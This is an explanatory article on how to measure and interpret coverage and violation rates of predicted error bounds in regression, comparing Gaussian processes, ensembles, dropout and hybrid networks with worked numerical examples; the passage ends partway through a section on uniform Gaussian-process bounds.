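# Coverage and violation rates of predicted uncertainty bounds in regression: Gaussian processes, ensembles and neural networks compared

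## What does it mean for a predicted error bound to hold?

Regression predicts a number from other numbers, such as the strength of a batch of concrete from its ingredients and age. A regression model learns from examples with known answers, then predicts the answer for new inputs. The prediction is almost never exactly right, so many models also give an error bound, as in "42 megapascals, give or take 5". These bounds matter most where errors are dangerous. For instance, a controller that steers a vehicle among other moving vehicles can use the bounds on their predicted motion to decide how much room to leave.

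To test whether a model's bounds are reliable, researchers run it on cases left out of its training and count how often the truth falls outside the bound. Published comparisons of Gaussian processes, ensembles and neural networks often rest on such counts. Two researchers can count correctly on the same model and still get very different rates, because "the truth" can mean two things here and "how often" can mean at least three.

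### Counting violations

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, use the standard set-up:

y = f(x) + noise

Here x is the input, which may consist of many numbers, and f is the *target function*. Its value f(x) is the unknown noise-free value that the model is meant to predict. An *observation* y is a measured value equal to f(x) plus random noise.

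For each input the model gives a prediction and a *predicted bound*, an interval from a lower limit L(x) to an upper limit U(x). If the interval is symmetric, the distance from the prediction to either edge is its *half-width*. Most intervals also come with a *nominal level*, such as 95%, which is the share of cases that they are supposed to contain. *Coverage* is the share that they do contain. With n test points, the counting formulas are:

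- coverage of f = (number of test points with L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x)) / n
- coverage of y = (number of test points with L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x)) / n
- violation rate = 1 − coverage

The table below applies them to ten test points with invented numbers.

| Point | Prediction | Half-width | f(x) | y | f(x) inside? | y inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | yes | no |
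| 3 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | no | yes |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 4.9 | yes | no |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | yes | no |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | yes | yes |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | yes | no |

At point 4 the prediction misses f(x) by 0.7, which is more than the half-width of 0.5. This is the only violation for f, so the violation rate is 1/10, or 10%, and the coverage is 90%. The half-widths add up to 7.0, so their average is 0.70.

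The same ten intervals miss y at points 2, 5, 7 and 10, a violation rate of 40%. At point 4, the interval does not contain f(x), but noise pushes y back inside it. A violation rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was counted against f(x) or y. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025), for example, describes its violation rate as how often the true function value falls outside the bound.

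### The true function or a new measurement

A *function interval* should contain f(x). Statisticians call it a confidence interval or, in Bayesian work, a credible interval. An *observation interval*, usually called a prediction interval, should contain a new y, including its noise. Which one is useful depends on the question. A physicist who measures a process with a noisy instrument mostly cares about f(x). *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient who asks how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The patient wants to know about y, because they will experience one outcome, not the average over similar patients.

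The two intervals account for different sources of uncertainty. *Model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about f(x) that more data or a better model could remove. The *noise variance*, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the scatter of y around f(x), which more data cannot remove. A function interval has to allow only for model uncertainty, while an observation interval has to allow for both. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) decomposes the total variance of a new y into the sum of the two parts. It adds the caveat that part of what one model treats as noise may be model uncertainty for a richer one. For example, a die roll is random to a model that ignores how the die left the hand, but a model with enough physical detail could predict it.

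Checking a correct interval against the wrong quantity gives a misleading violation rate. Suppose the model's error in predicting f(x) and the noise are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The error in predicting a new y then has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The correct 95% function interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.3 ≈ 0.59, and the correct 95% observation interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98. If a tester checks the function interval against new observations, about 24% will fall outside it instead of 5%, and the model will wrongly seem overconfident. Checking the observation interval against f(x) gives about 0.1% violations, which makes the model wrongly seem far too cautious.

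More training data makes the mismatch worse. Model uncertainty shrinks towards zero, and the function interval shrinks with it, while the half-width of the observation interval never drops below 1.96 × 0.4 ≈ 0.78. A very good model's function intervals would therefore miss almost every new observation. With real data, f(x) is unknown, so counting function violations directly requires simulated data or some other substitute.

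### On average, at one input, or everywhere at once

Even with the target settled, "95% coverage" can mean different things. *Average coverage* is the share of intervals that hold across all inputs. The other two kinds are defined by imagining that researchers draw new training data and retrain the model many times. *Pointwise coverage* is the share of these repetitions in which the interval at one fixed input holds, and *simultaneous coverage* is the share in which the intervals at all inputs hold at once. *Predictive Interval Models for Non-parametric Regression* (2014) expresses pointwise coverage as the probability that f(x) lies in the interval, taken separately for each x, and simultaneous coverage as the probability that f(x) lies in the interval for all x. Moving "for all x" inside the probability makes the requirement much harder to meet.

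Take a model that predicts at only four inputs, A to D, and suppose that researchers train it on 20 separate data sets.

| Input | Data sets in which the interval contains f | Pointwise coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| B | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| C | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| D | 17 of 20 | 85% |

Of the 80 intervals, 76 hold, so average coverage is 95%. Pointwise coverage at D is 85%. If the one failure at C and the three at D happened in four different data sets, all four intervals held in 16 of the 20 data sets, and simultaneous coverage is 80%. A developer could truthfully advertise 95% coverage, but a user who needs predictions only at D would see a violation rate of 15%, three times the 5% they would expect.

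The gap can be much larger. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predicted ranges for patients' outcomes are right 95% of the time over all patients but never right for patients under 25. This can happen if patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total. Most people would want pointwise coverage from their doctor, but Barber and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee it for y with intervals of finite expected length without making assumptions about the data.

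In ordinary curve fitting, too, intervals can have good coverage on average but poor coverage in places. Gu and Wahba studied intervals for smoothing splines, which are smooth curves drawn through noisy data. About 95% of the intervals at the data points contain the true curve, which they call an "across-the-function" property. But coverage tends to fall below the nominal level where the true curve has sharp peaks or kinks, and to rise above it where the curve is smooth. Coverage can be even more uneven for neural networks. Sluijterman and colleagues trained networks on 100 simulated data sets and used two popular methods to build 80% intervals for the true function f(x). At some inputs the intervals contained f(x) in every simulation, and at others they hardly ever did.

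Simultaneous coverage drops less when the intervals tend to fail together. If ten intervals each hold 95% of the time and fail independently, all ten hold at once only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. *Design-Based Inference for Time-Series GMM* (2026) reports a similar drop for 90% intervals around an effect at several time horizons, with average coverage close to 90% but simultaneous coverage of about one-half. Sluijterman and colleagues give an example with no drop, in which f(x) = ax and only the slope a is unknown. A correct 95% interval for a gives an interval for f(x) at every x, and these intervals are all right or all wrong together. Pointwise and simultaneous coverage are therefore both 95%, but a test on any single trained model gives a coverage of either 100% or 0%.

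Average coverage is the weakest of these requirements, but giving up the guarantee for each individual case can make intervals much shorter, as Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) point out in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*. When they estimated how growing up in different US neighbourhoods affects children's later prospects, their intervals with guaranteed average coverage were on average 12–25% as long as the conventional ones. This trade-off suits a researcher interested in neighbourhoods as a group, but not a safety engineer who must rely on a particular prediction. Most violation rates in machine-learning papers are averages over test points, so they mainly support claims about average coverage.

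### How often a bound should fail

The right violation rate depends on the coverage an interval is meant to provide, so lower is not always better. Many models give a standard deviation, σ (sigma), for the error of each prediction, and researchers turn it into an interval by going a fixed number of sigmas to either side of the prediction. If the errors are Gaussian and σ is correct, a 2-sigma interval should fail in 4.55% of cases and a 3-sigma interval in 0.27%, or about one in 370. A 5% violation rate is therefore far too high for a 3-sigma interval, though it is right for a 95% interval.

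A *worst-case bound* is a limit that the error |f(x) − prediction| should not exceed at any x, provided that certain assumptions about f are true. The usual assumption is a known *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how steeply the function can change. If f cannot change by more than 10 per unit of x, and the nearest training point is 0.1 away, then f(x) differs from its value at that point by at most 1. The bound is not probabilistic, so its nominal violation rate is zero, and a single genuine violation shows that some assumption was false. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2025), in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks*, prefer worst-case bounds for safety-critical systems because ignoring rare events there can have severe consequences. Worst-case intervals are usually wider than probabilistic ones.

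This difference affects how to interpret a violation rate. In one experiment by Ataei and colleagues, K-DAREK, a neural network with a worst-case bound, had an average violation rate of 0.27% over ten repetitions. This happens to be the nominal rate of a 3-sigma Gaussian interval, for which it would have been ideal, but for a worst-case bound it is a small failure.

### Calibration, tightness and efficiency

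*Calibration* is the agreement between measured coverage and the nominal level. It can fail in either direction: a 95% interval that contains the truth every time is miscalibrated too, because it is wider than it needs to be. (Haußmann and colleagues use the word more broadly. For them a calibrated model's probabilities are right at every level, while coverage concerns one level at a time, so Haußmann and colleagues note that a model can have correct coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others.)

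Calibration is separate from *tightness*, which is how narrow the intervals are. In the table of ten test points, multiplying every half-width by 1.5 would remove the one violation of f and raise the average half-width from 0.70 to 1.05, but it would add no information about f. Half-widths of 1,000 would also give zero violations but be useless. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing their own method, that a low violation rate does not show that a bound is tight, since any sufficiently wide bound achieves it. Some papers report the half-width of the interval and others the full width, which is twice as large, so a reader has to check which is used before comparing numbers.

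*Efficiency*, meaning how little memory, computation and time a model needs, is not necessarily connected with either. In a test by Ataei and colleagues on the function cos(x) with 1,000 training points, the Gaussian process had only five *learnable parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts), against about 200 for each of the other models, and it had the tightest bounds, with an average of 0.02. But its 3-sigma intervals missed the true function at 36% of test points, the highest violation rate in the comparison and more than 100 times the nominal 0.27%. It was also the slowest model at making predictions, despite having the fewest parameters.

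### The models

A *Gaussian process* combines the training data with an assumption about how similar the values of f are at nearby inputs, which determines which functions remain plausible. Its prediction at x is the average of those functions at x, and its uncertainty is their spread there, which is normally small near training points and larger far from them. An exact Gaussian process must keep the training data to make predictions.

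An *ensemble* is a set of models, usually neural networks, trained separately for the same task, for example from different random starting points. The prediction is the average of their outputs. The bound is wide where the outputs are far apart and narrow where they are close together, even if they are all wrong in the same way.

A *single neural network* passes the input through layers of simple calculations whose weights it learned from the training data. In its basic form, it gives a prediction but no bound. Developers have to add one, for instance by training the network to output a variance as well, or by limiting how steeply its output can change and deriving a worst-case bound from that limit.

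## How do Gaussian processes, ensembles and neural networks produce their bounds?

Ataei and colleagues use 3-sigma intervals for Gaussian processes, ensembles and two hybrids called SNGP and DUE, which are neural networks with a Gaussian process as their last layer. Each method calculates sigma differently. Unless stated otherwise, the worked examples below also use 3-sigma intervals, which have a nominal violation rate of 0.27%.

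### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions. As Rasmussen and Williams (2006) explain in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before any data come in, their mean is usually zero, and a formula called the *kernel* gives the covariance between the values at each pair of inputs. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel, also known as the RBF (radial basis function) kernel:

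k(x, x′) = σ_f² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The amplitude σ_f is the typical distance of f from its mean. The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far x has to move before f can change much, and the values of f at inputs many length-scales apart are nearly unrelated. These two numbers and the noise variance σ_n² are the model's *hyperparameters*.

Training data make some functions far more plausible than others. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the resulting mean and variance of f(x):

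- mean = cᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y
- variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ c

Here y is the vector of the N observed values, K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, c is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the prediction. The variance is σ_f², its value before any data are observed, minus a term for the information about f(x) in the training data.

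With a single training point, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Let σ_f = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ_n² = 0.1, and take an input x at distance 1 from the training point. The kernel value is exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607, which gives:

- prediction = 0.607 / (1 + 0.1) × y ≈ 0.55y
- variance of f(x) = 1 − 0.607² / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.666
- variance of a new observation = 0.666 + 0.1 = 0.766

The standard deviations are 0.816 and 0.875, so the function and observation intervals have half-widths of 2.45 and 2.62. The table gives the same calculation at other distances, for an observed value of y = 2.

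| Distance from the training point | Prediction | Half-width for f(x) | Half-width for a new y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.97 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 3.15 |

The noise variance appears twice. Inside the inverse, it reduces the weight of the training values, because a noisy value gives less information about f. Adding it again at the end turns the interval for the function into an interval for observations. This second step is easy to overlook. Nemani and colleagues explain it correctly, but a few pages later they call the variance without the added noise the total predictive uncertainty.

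The observed values y appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance. This is a property of Gaussian distributions. Learning the value of one variable shifts the expected value of a related one by an amount that depends on the value learned, but it reduces the variance by an amount that depends only on how strongly the two are related. If the training value in the example had been 20 instead of 2, the prediction at distance 1 would be 11.0 instead of 1.10, but the half-width would still be 2.45, even though a value 19 standard deviations from the prior mean is a strong sign that the amplitude is wrong. Because the variance does not depend on y, engineers who know the hyperparameters can work out, before taking a new measurement, where it would narrow the intervals most.

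### Kernels and hyperparameters that do not fit

The observed values do affect the width indirectly, because developers use them to choose the hyperparameters. The usual method is to maximise the log marginal likelihood, a measure of how probable the hyperparameters make the training data:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ_n² I| − (N/2) log 2π

The first term favours hyperparameters that fit the data well, and the second penalises those that could fit almost any data. If the search ends at the wrong values, the variance formula still gives a result, which can be far too small.

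Suppose that f has a length-scale of 1, but the fitted length-scale is 3. The model then overestimates how strongly f at the training point is correlated with f nearby. At distance 1 it gives a half-width of 1.30 instead of 2.45. Its prediction is also less accurate, and the true standard deviation of its error is 0.88. The interval therefore misses f in about 14% of cases, roughly 50 times the nominal rate. Underestimating the noise variance makes the interval too narrow close to the data. If the true noise variance is 0.1 and the fitted one is 0.001, the predicted curve passes almost exactly through the noisy training value. The half-width at that point is about 0.09, and the interval misses f in 76% of cases.

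The fitted amplitude can be wrong because there are too few data. With one training point and a known noise variance of 0.1, the likelihood is highest when σ_f² + 0.1 = y². If the true amplitude is 1 but y happens to be 0.4, the fitted σ_f² is only 0.06. Far from the training point, the half-width is then 0.73 when it should be 3. Larger data sets make such errors less likely. A full Bayesian treatment would average over plausible hyperparameters, which would usually widen the intervals. Nemani and colleagues consider this difficult and of little added value, and say that the usual practice is to take the single best estimate. That seems reasonable with plenty of data but risky with only a few points.

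Even the best hyperparameters do not correct a kernel of the wrong form. Rasmussen and Williams note that functions drawn from the squared exponential kernel can be differentiated any number of times, which makes them extremely smooth. If f jumps between two training points, the model will interpolate smoothly and give a narrow interval that does not contain f near the jump. Gu and Wahba's smoothing splines had the same problem at peaks and kinks. A model with a single noise variance for all inputs will also give observation intervals that are too narrow wherever the noise is stronger than average.

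Far from the data, the variance levels off at σ_f², as the last rows of the table show. However, Nemani and colleagues point out that the error may keep growing as the model extrapolates further, for example if f follows a rising trend while the prediction returns to zero. They add that Gaussian processes were originally meant for interpolation, so extreme extrapolation is a somewhat unfair test. In every case, the interval depends on the assumption that f behaves like a typical function from the fitted kernel.

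### Ensembles

An ensemble makes no explicit assumption about smoothness. Its M members usually have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give the intuition for treating the spread of the members' predictions as model uncertainty: training pulls the predictions together where there are data, but they remain diverse elsewhere.

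Suppose five ensemble members predict 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 at the same input. Their average is 2.0, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.10. Dividing by M − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.158, so a half-width of three standard deviations is 0.47. Some authors, including Nemani and colleagues, divide by M instead, which gives 0.42. The difference shrinks as M grows, but at M = 5 dividing by M makes the interval 11% narrower.

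Five values also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Even if f(x) were drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the members' predictions, a 3-sigma interval computed from five members would miss f(x) about 5% of the time instead of 0.27%.

A *percentile interval* avoids the Gaussian assumption. For a nominal level of 95%, it runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the members' predictions, which is 1.81 to 2.19 here if the percentiles are interpolated. This method needs many members because the interval cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest predictions. If f(x) were drawn from the same distribution as the five members, it would be the smallest or largest of the six values a third of the time, so the nominal 95% interval would miss it at least that often. Under the same assumption, at least 39 members are needed for even the full range of predictions to contain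 f(x) 95% of the time.

All of these are function intervals. To get an observation interval, the members must also predict the noise. In a *deep ensemble*, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, each member m has two outputs, a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m². The *law of total variance* combines them:

variance of y = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

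The first term represents noise and the second represents model uncertainty. If every member in the example predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the total is 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275, and the half-width more than triples, from 0.47 to 1.57 (or from 0.42 to 1.56 when dividing by M). *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) evaluates an ensemble without a noise output, using networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. It warns against reading the ensemble's spread as total uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval.

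### Why ensemble members agree too much

An ensemble's spread works as an error bound only if its members differ from each other by about as much as they differ from the truth. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes a case in which they did not. Ten networks learned to imitate a detailed physics simulation of a car's bumper beam in a crash. Nine of them reached nearly the same accuracy, with errors of about 2.5% on unseen crashes, roughly half the error of a competing network trained with dropout. In two test crashes, the predictions of these nine fell within a band 2.4 to 3.7 mm wide but shared a systematic error larger than the band. At one point on the beam, the 2-sigma interval contained the simulated value only 5% of the time instead of about 95%.

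One source of shared errors is *regularisation*, which discourages complicated functions during training and may cause all the members to smooth over the same details. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a simulated function that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where there is a lot. Their deep ensemble missed the wiggles on the left, where its spread stayed small and its noise outputs were much too large. The best variance output for a member is the average squared distance between y and its prediction, which equals the noise variance plus the squared error in predicting f, so the members' shared error was counted as noise.

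So the function interval was too narrow, while the error in the noise output helps to widen the observation interval. This rescue depends on inputs like those in the training data. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) makes the dependence precise for deep ensembles that model atoms, using this identity:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the ensemble's prediction + variance of the members' predictions

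Suppose the true value in the earlier example is 4. The ensemble's prediction of 2.0 has a squared error of 4, the variance of the members (dividing by M) is 0.02, and the members' own squared errors average 4.02. If each variance output equalled its member's squared error, the total variance would be 4.02 + 0.02 = 4.04, slightly more than the ensemble's squared error, and the interval would be wide enough. With variance outputs of 0.25, the total is only 0.27, and the 3-sigma half-width of 1.56 is smaller than the error of 2. In the atomistic models, the total uncertainty was about right or slightly cautious on familiar data and too small on unseen data. That failure comes from the variance outputs because, by the identity, the total can be too small only if they underestimate the members' squared errors, on average, by more than twice the variance between members.

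The members also share their training data, so their spread leaves out how much the predictions would change with a different sample. Jiménez and colleagues argue that such an ensemble captures the randomness of the training procedure but misses the randomness of the data. In the extreme case of linear regression with one slope to learn, every member ends up with the same slope regardless of its starting point, so the spread is zero even if the slope was fitted to three noisy measurements. Training each member on a random resample of the data restores some of this variation, though Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, cite several studies in which such resampling harmed ensembles of neural networks.

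*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) generalizes this criticism. If the training objective determines the predictor uniquely, disagreement between ensemble members falls below the real model uncertainty, as in the slope example. If the objective leaves something undetermined, disagreement reflects the random starting weights. For instance, let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let x₂ be zero in all the training data. Ordinary gradient descent then never changes w₂, so each member keeps its starting value. At a test input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the spread is the standard deviation α of the starting weights. If w₂ could plausibly vary with a standard deviation of τ = 1, the interval is ten times too narrow with α = 0.1 and ten times too wide with α = 10. In general, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times what it should be. Few developers consider this when choosing starting weights.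 Practical ensembles stop training early and tune α, so *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* places them somewhere between the two cases.

Dern and colleagues reach a related result for networks that have more parameters than training points, which includes most modern ones. They study a simplified network with D random features, of which only the last layer learns. The average over infinitely many such networks is exactly the prediction of one infinitely wide network, so the spread of an ensemble measures how far predictions would move if the networks were made larger. Under the special assumption that the features are Gaussian, they get

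variance between members = V(x) · S / (D − N − 1)

where V(x) is the variance that a noise-free Gaussian process would give, S does not depend on x, and N is the number of training points. The ensemble then widens and narrows in the same places as the Gaussian process, but its scale depends on D. With six training points, going from 200 to 400 features roughly halves the variance, although nobody has learned anything new about f. Without the Gaussian assumption, even the pattern can differ. In an experiment with six training points and 200 features of the ReLU type, common in neural networks, the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's variance differed substantially across the inputs. How far such results carry over to fully trained networks is less certain, since random-feature models leave out much of what happens in deep learning.

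Pearce and colleagues tried to repair the ensemble by giving each member a random set of "anchor" weights and penalising it for moving away from them. The anchors are drawn from the prior, the distribution that the weights are assumed to have before training. In a simplified Gaussian setting, the predictions have the correct average, but their spread is generally still too small. Suppose one weight has a prior variance of 1 and is measured once with noise variance 0.1. The correct variance after the measurement is 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.091, the same as for the Gaussian process at distance 0. The anchored ensemble gives 0.091² ≈ 0.0083, so its interval is less than a third as wide as it should be, again because all the members fit the same noisy value. The spread is correct for weights that the data give no information about. Pearce and colleagues argue that large networks partly satisfy this condition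 and a second one that also makes the spread correct.

To save computation, some developers build ensembles whose members share their early layers, called a trunk, and differ only near the output. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared such an ensemble, built to predict a robot's motion, with one whose members were trained independently. Independent training roughly halved the overconfidence, so the shared trunk explains only part of it. At 100 steps ahead, the independent ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2, and its 1-sigma intervals contained the truth 15% of the time instead of 68%.

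Even so, deep ensembles were better calibrated than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, though the advantage shrinks when developers calibrate the individual members first. But the theory gives no reason to expect 3 sigmas of spread to contain f in 99.73% of cases.

### Single networks

A single network can also have two outputs, like one member of a deep ensemble. Developers train it to minimise the following loss, summed over the training points:

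½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The first term increases with the variance, and the second is large when the variance is small and the prediction is far off. For a single residual r = y − μ, the loss is lowest at σ² = r². The interval μ ± 3σ is an observation interval, and using it assumes that the error in predicting f at new inputs is no larger than the training residuals indicate. Overfitting breaks this assumption. If the network passes exactly through its training points, the residuals are zero, and the loss keeps falling as σ² shrinks towards zero. The network has no function interval because it does not represent uncertainty about its weights.

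*Monte Carlo dropout* gets its uncertainty from *dropout*, a training technique that sets a random share of the network's weights or units to zero at each step. Developers normally switch dropout off for predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and use the mean and spread of the outputs. This takes only a few extra lines of code, which helps to explain the method's popularity. As with an ensemble, the spread alone gives a function interval, and the developer has to add a noise variance to get an interval for observations.

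Dropout intervals rely on the assumption that the dropout rate produces about as much variation in the predictions as there is real uncertainty. Consider a model with one weight, which predicts wx. Dropout removes the weight with probability p and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. The standard deviation of the output is then |wx| · √(p/(1 − p)), which is half the size of the prediction at a dropout rate of 20% and 23% of it at a rate of 5%. This ratio does not depend on the amount of training data. At x = 0 the standard deviation is zero, whatever the true uncertainty is. In a real network the effects of many removals partly cancel, and the relation is less direct, but Nemani and colleagues also found that the uncertainty changed a good deal with the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network. An interval may therefore be too narrow simply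 because the dropout rate was too low.

Dropout can be seen as a special case of *variational inference*. In Bayesian statistics, the training data determine a *posterior distribution*, which says how plausible each setting of the weights is. For a large network, calculating it exactly is hopeless. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to minimise

D(q ‖ prior) − average under q of log p(data | weights)

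where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first term keeps q near the assumptions made before training, and the second rewards weights that fit the data. Minimising this expression also minimises the divergence of q from the true posterior. To make a prediction, the developer draws weights from q many times, runs the network with each draw, and takes the spread.

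A popular version, called *mean-field*, gives each weight its own independent Gaussian distribution, so the network learns two numbers per weight instead of one. Ignoring the correlations between weights can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. Suppose two weights each have a true posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because a wider one would put too much probability on combinations that are very unlikely under the posterior. If the prediction at some input is w₁ + w₂, its true variance is 3.8 but the approximation gives 0.38, so the interval is about three times too narrow. If the prediction is w₁ − w₂, the true variance is 0.2 and the approximation still gives 0.38, so the interval is too wide.

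The average effect can look mild. In simulations for *Variational bagging* (2025), 95% observation intervals from a network with variational inference contained about 93% of new values. *Variational bagging* attributes the shortfall both to the simulated noise, which had heavier tails than the Gaussian noise the model assumed, and to the approximation being too narrow. Fitting the model to many resampled data sets and combining the results restored the coverage. Because observation intervals include noise, they can hide a much larger shortfall in the model uncertainty, so the 93% figure is little guide to how often intervals for f would have contained f.

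### Networks that end in a Gaussian process

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) are designed to combine the flexibility of a neural network with the variance of a Gaussian process, which grows away from the data. The network turns the input x into features h(x), and a Gaussian process predicts the output from them. Its kernel uses the distance between h(x) and h(x′) instead of the distance between x and x′.

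This works only if inputs that are far apart also have features that are far apart. Ordinary training does not ensure it. A network may map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as *feature collapse*. The Gaussian process then finds training data close by and returns a narrow interval. To prevent this, SNGP and DUE try to keep the distance between features within fixed multiples of the distance between inputs:

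a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

Two design choices serve this purpose. With *residual connections*, each layer adds its result g(x) to its input x instead of replacing it. *Spectral normalization* limits how much g can stretch distances. After each training step, the software computes the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and if that factor exceeds the limit, it scales the matrix down to meet the limit. If g stretches distances by at most 0.9, then x + g(x) keeps any two inputs at least 0.1 times and at most 1.9 times as far apart as before. A limit of 1 or more no longer guarantees a minimum distance between them. A very low limit prevents the network from learning complicated functions, so developers have to tune the limit.

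SNGP and DUE differ mainly in how they approximate the Gaussian process, which takes too long to compute exactly on large data sets. SNGP uses *random features*: it replaces the kernel with a finite set of cosine waves of random frequency and learns a weight for each. The waves extend across the whole feature space, so enough data in one region can determine all of the weights. The variance then shrinks everywhere, even where there are no training examples. Ataei and colleagues note that SNGP's uncertainty may go to zero as the data set grows. Its intervals therefore assume that there are enough random features for the amount of data and that the network's features preserve distance.

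DUE summarises the training data with *inducing points*, a small set of learned locations in feature space, and its predictions depend on the data only through them. Ataei and colleagues warn of poor uncertainty estimates when there are too few inducing points or when they leave parts of the feature space uncovered. The intervals can then be too wide or too narrow. With a fixed kernel, the variance far from every inducing point returns to its starting value σ_f², which may make the interval too wide if there were training data nearby. But training also adjusts the kernel, and a shortage of inducing points can favour a long length-scale, because a smoother function needs fewer points to summarise it. The function interval is then too narrow for the same reason as in the Gaussian process with ℓ = 3. In one test with 50 training points, nine random features for SNGP and nine inducing points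 for DUE, Ataei and colleagues found that both methods gave intervals of almost the same width across all inputs, with little of the narrowing near data that the Gaussian-process layer was supposed to provide.

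## Can a method guarantee that its bounds hold?

Some methods come with a proof that their bounds hold, either always or with a stated probability. Every such proof has conditions, and a developer who cannot check them has no guarantee in practice. The table compares three kinds of guarantee.

| Method | What the interval should contain | Where | How reliably | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
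| Gaussian-process uniform bound | f(x) | At all inputs at once | With a chosen probability, such as 95% | The kernel and its hyperparameters suit f |
| Lipschitz bound | f(x) | At all inputs at once | Always | The developer knows upper limits on the steepness of f and on the noise |
| Split conformal prediction | A new y | On average over inputs | With at least a chosen probability | New cases come from the same source as the calibration cases |

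### Gaussian-process bounds for all inputs at once

If the kernel is right, a 3-sigma Gaussian-process interval contains f(x) at any one input with probability 99.73%. A controller that relies on 1,000 inputs needs simultaneous coverage, which can be as low as 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7% and is hard to calculate. A *uniform error bound* avoids the calculation by making every interval wider by the same factor:

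|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ √β · σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here σ(x) is the model's standard deviation for f(x), and δ is the probability of failure that the developer is willing to accept.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, studied an algorithm that searches for the maximum of an unknown function, such as the warmest spot in a building full of temperature sensors. At each step it takes a measurement where mean(x) + √β · σ(x) is largest. In their simplest case, there is a finite number |D| of possible inputs, and f is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. A suitable β then follows from two facts. A Gaussian variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2), and the probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities.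 The sum is at most |D| · exp(−β/2), and setting this equal to δ gives

β = 2 log(|D| / δ)

For 1,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the half-width is 4.45σ. For a million inputs it is 5.80σ, only about 30% wider. Srinivas and colleagues also need the bounds to hold after every new measurement, so they divide δ among the rounds t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives β = 2 log(|D|t²π² / (6δ)). In round 10, with 1,000 inputs, the half-width is 5.48σ.

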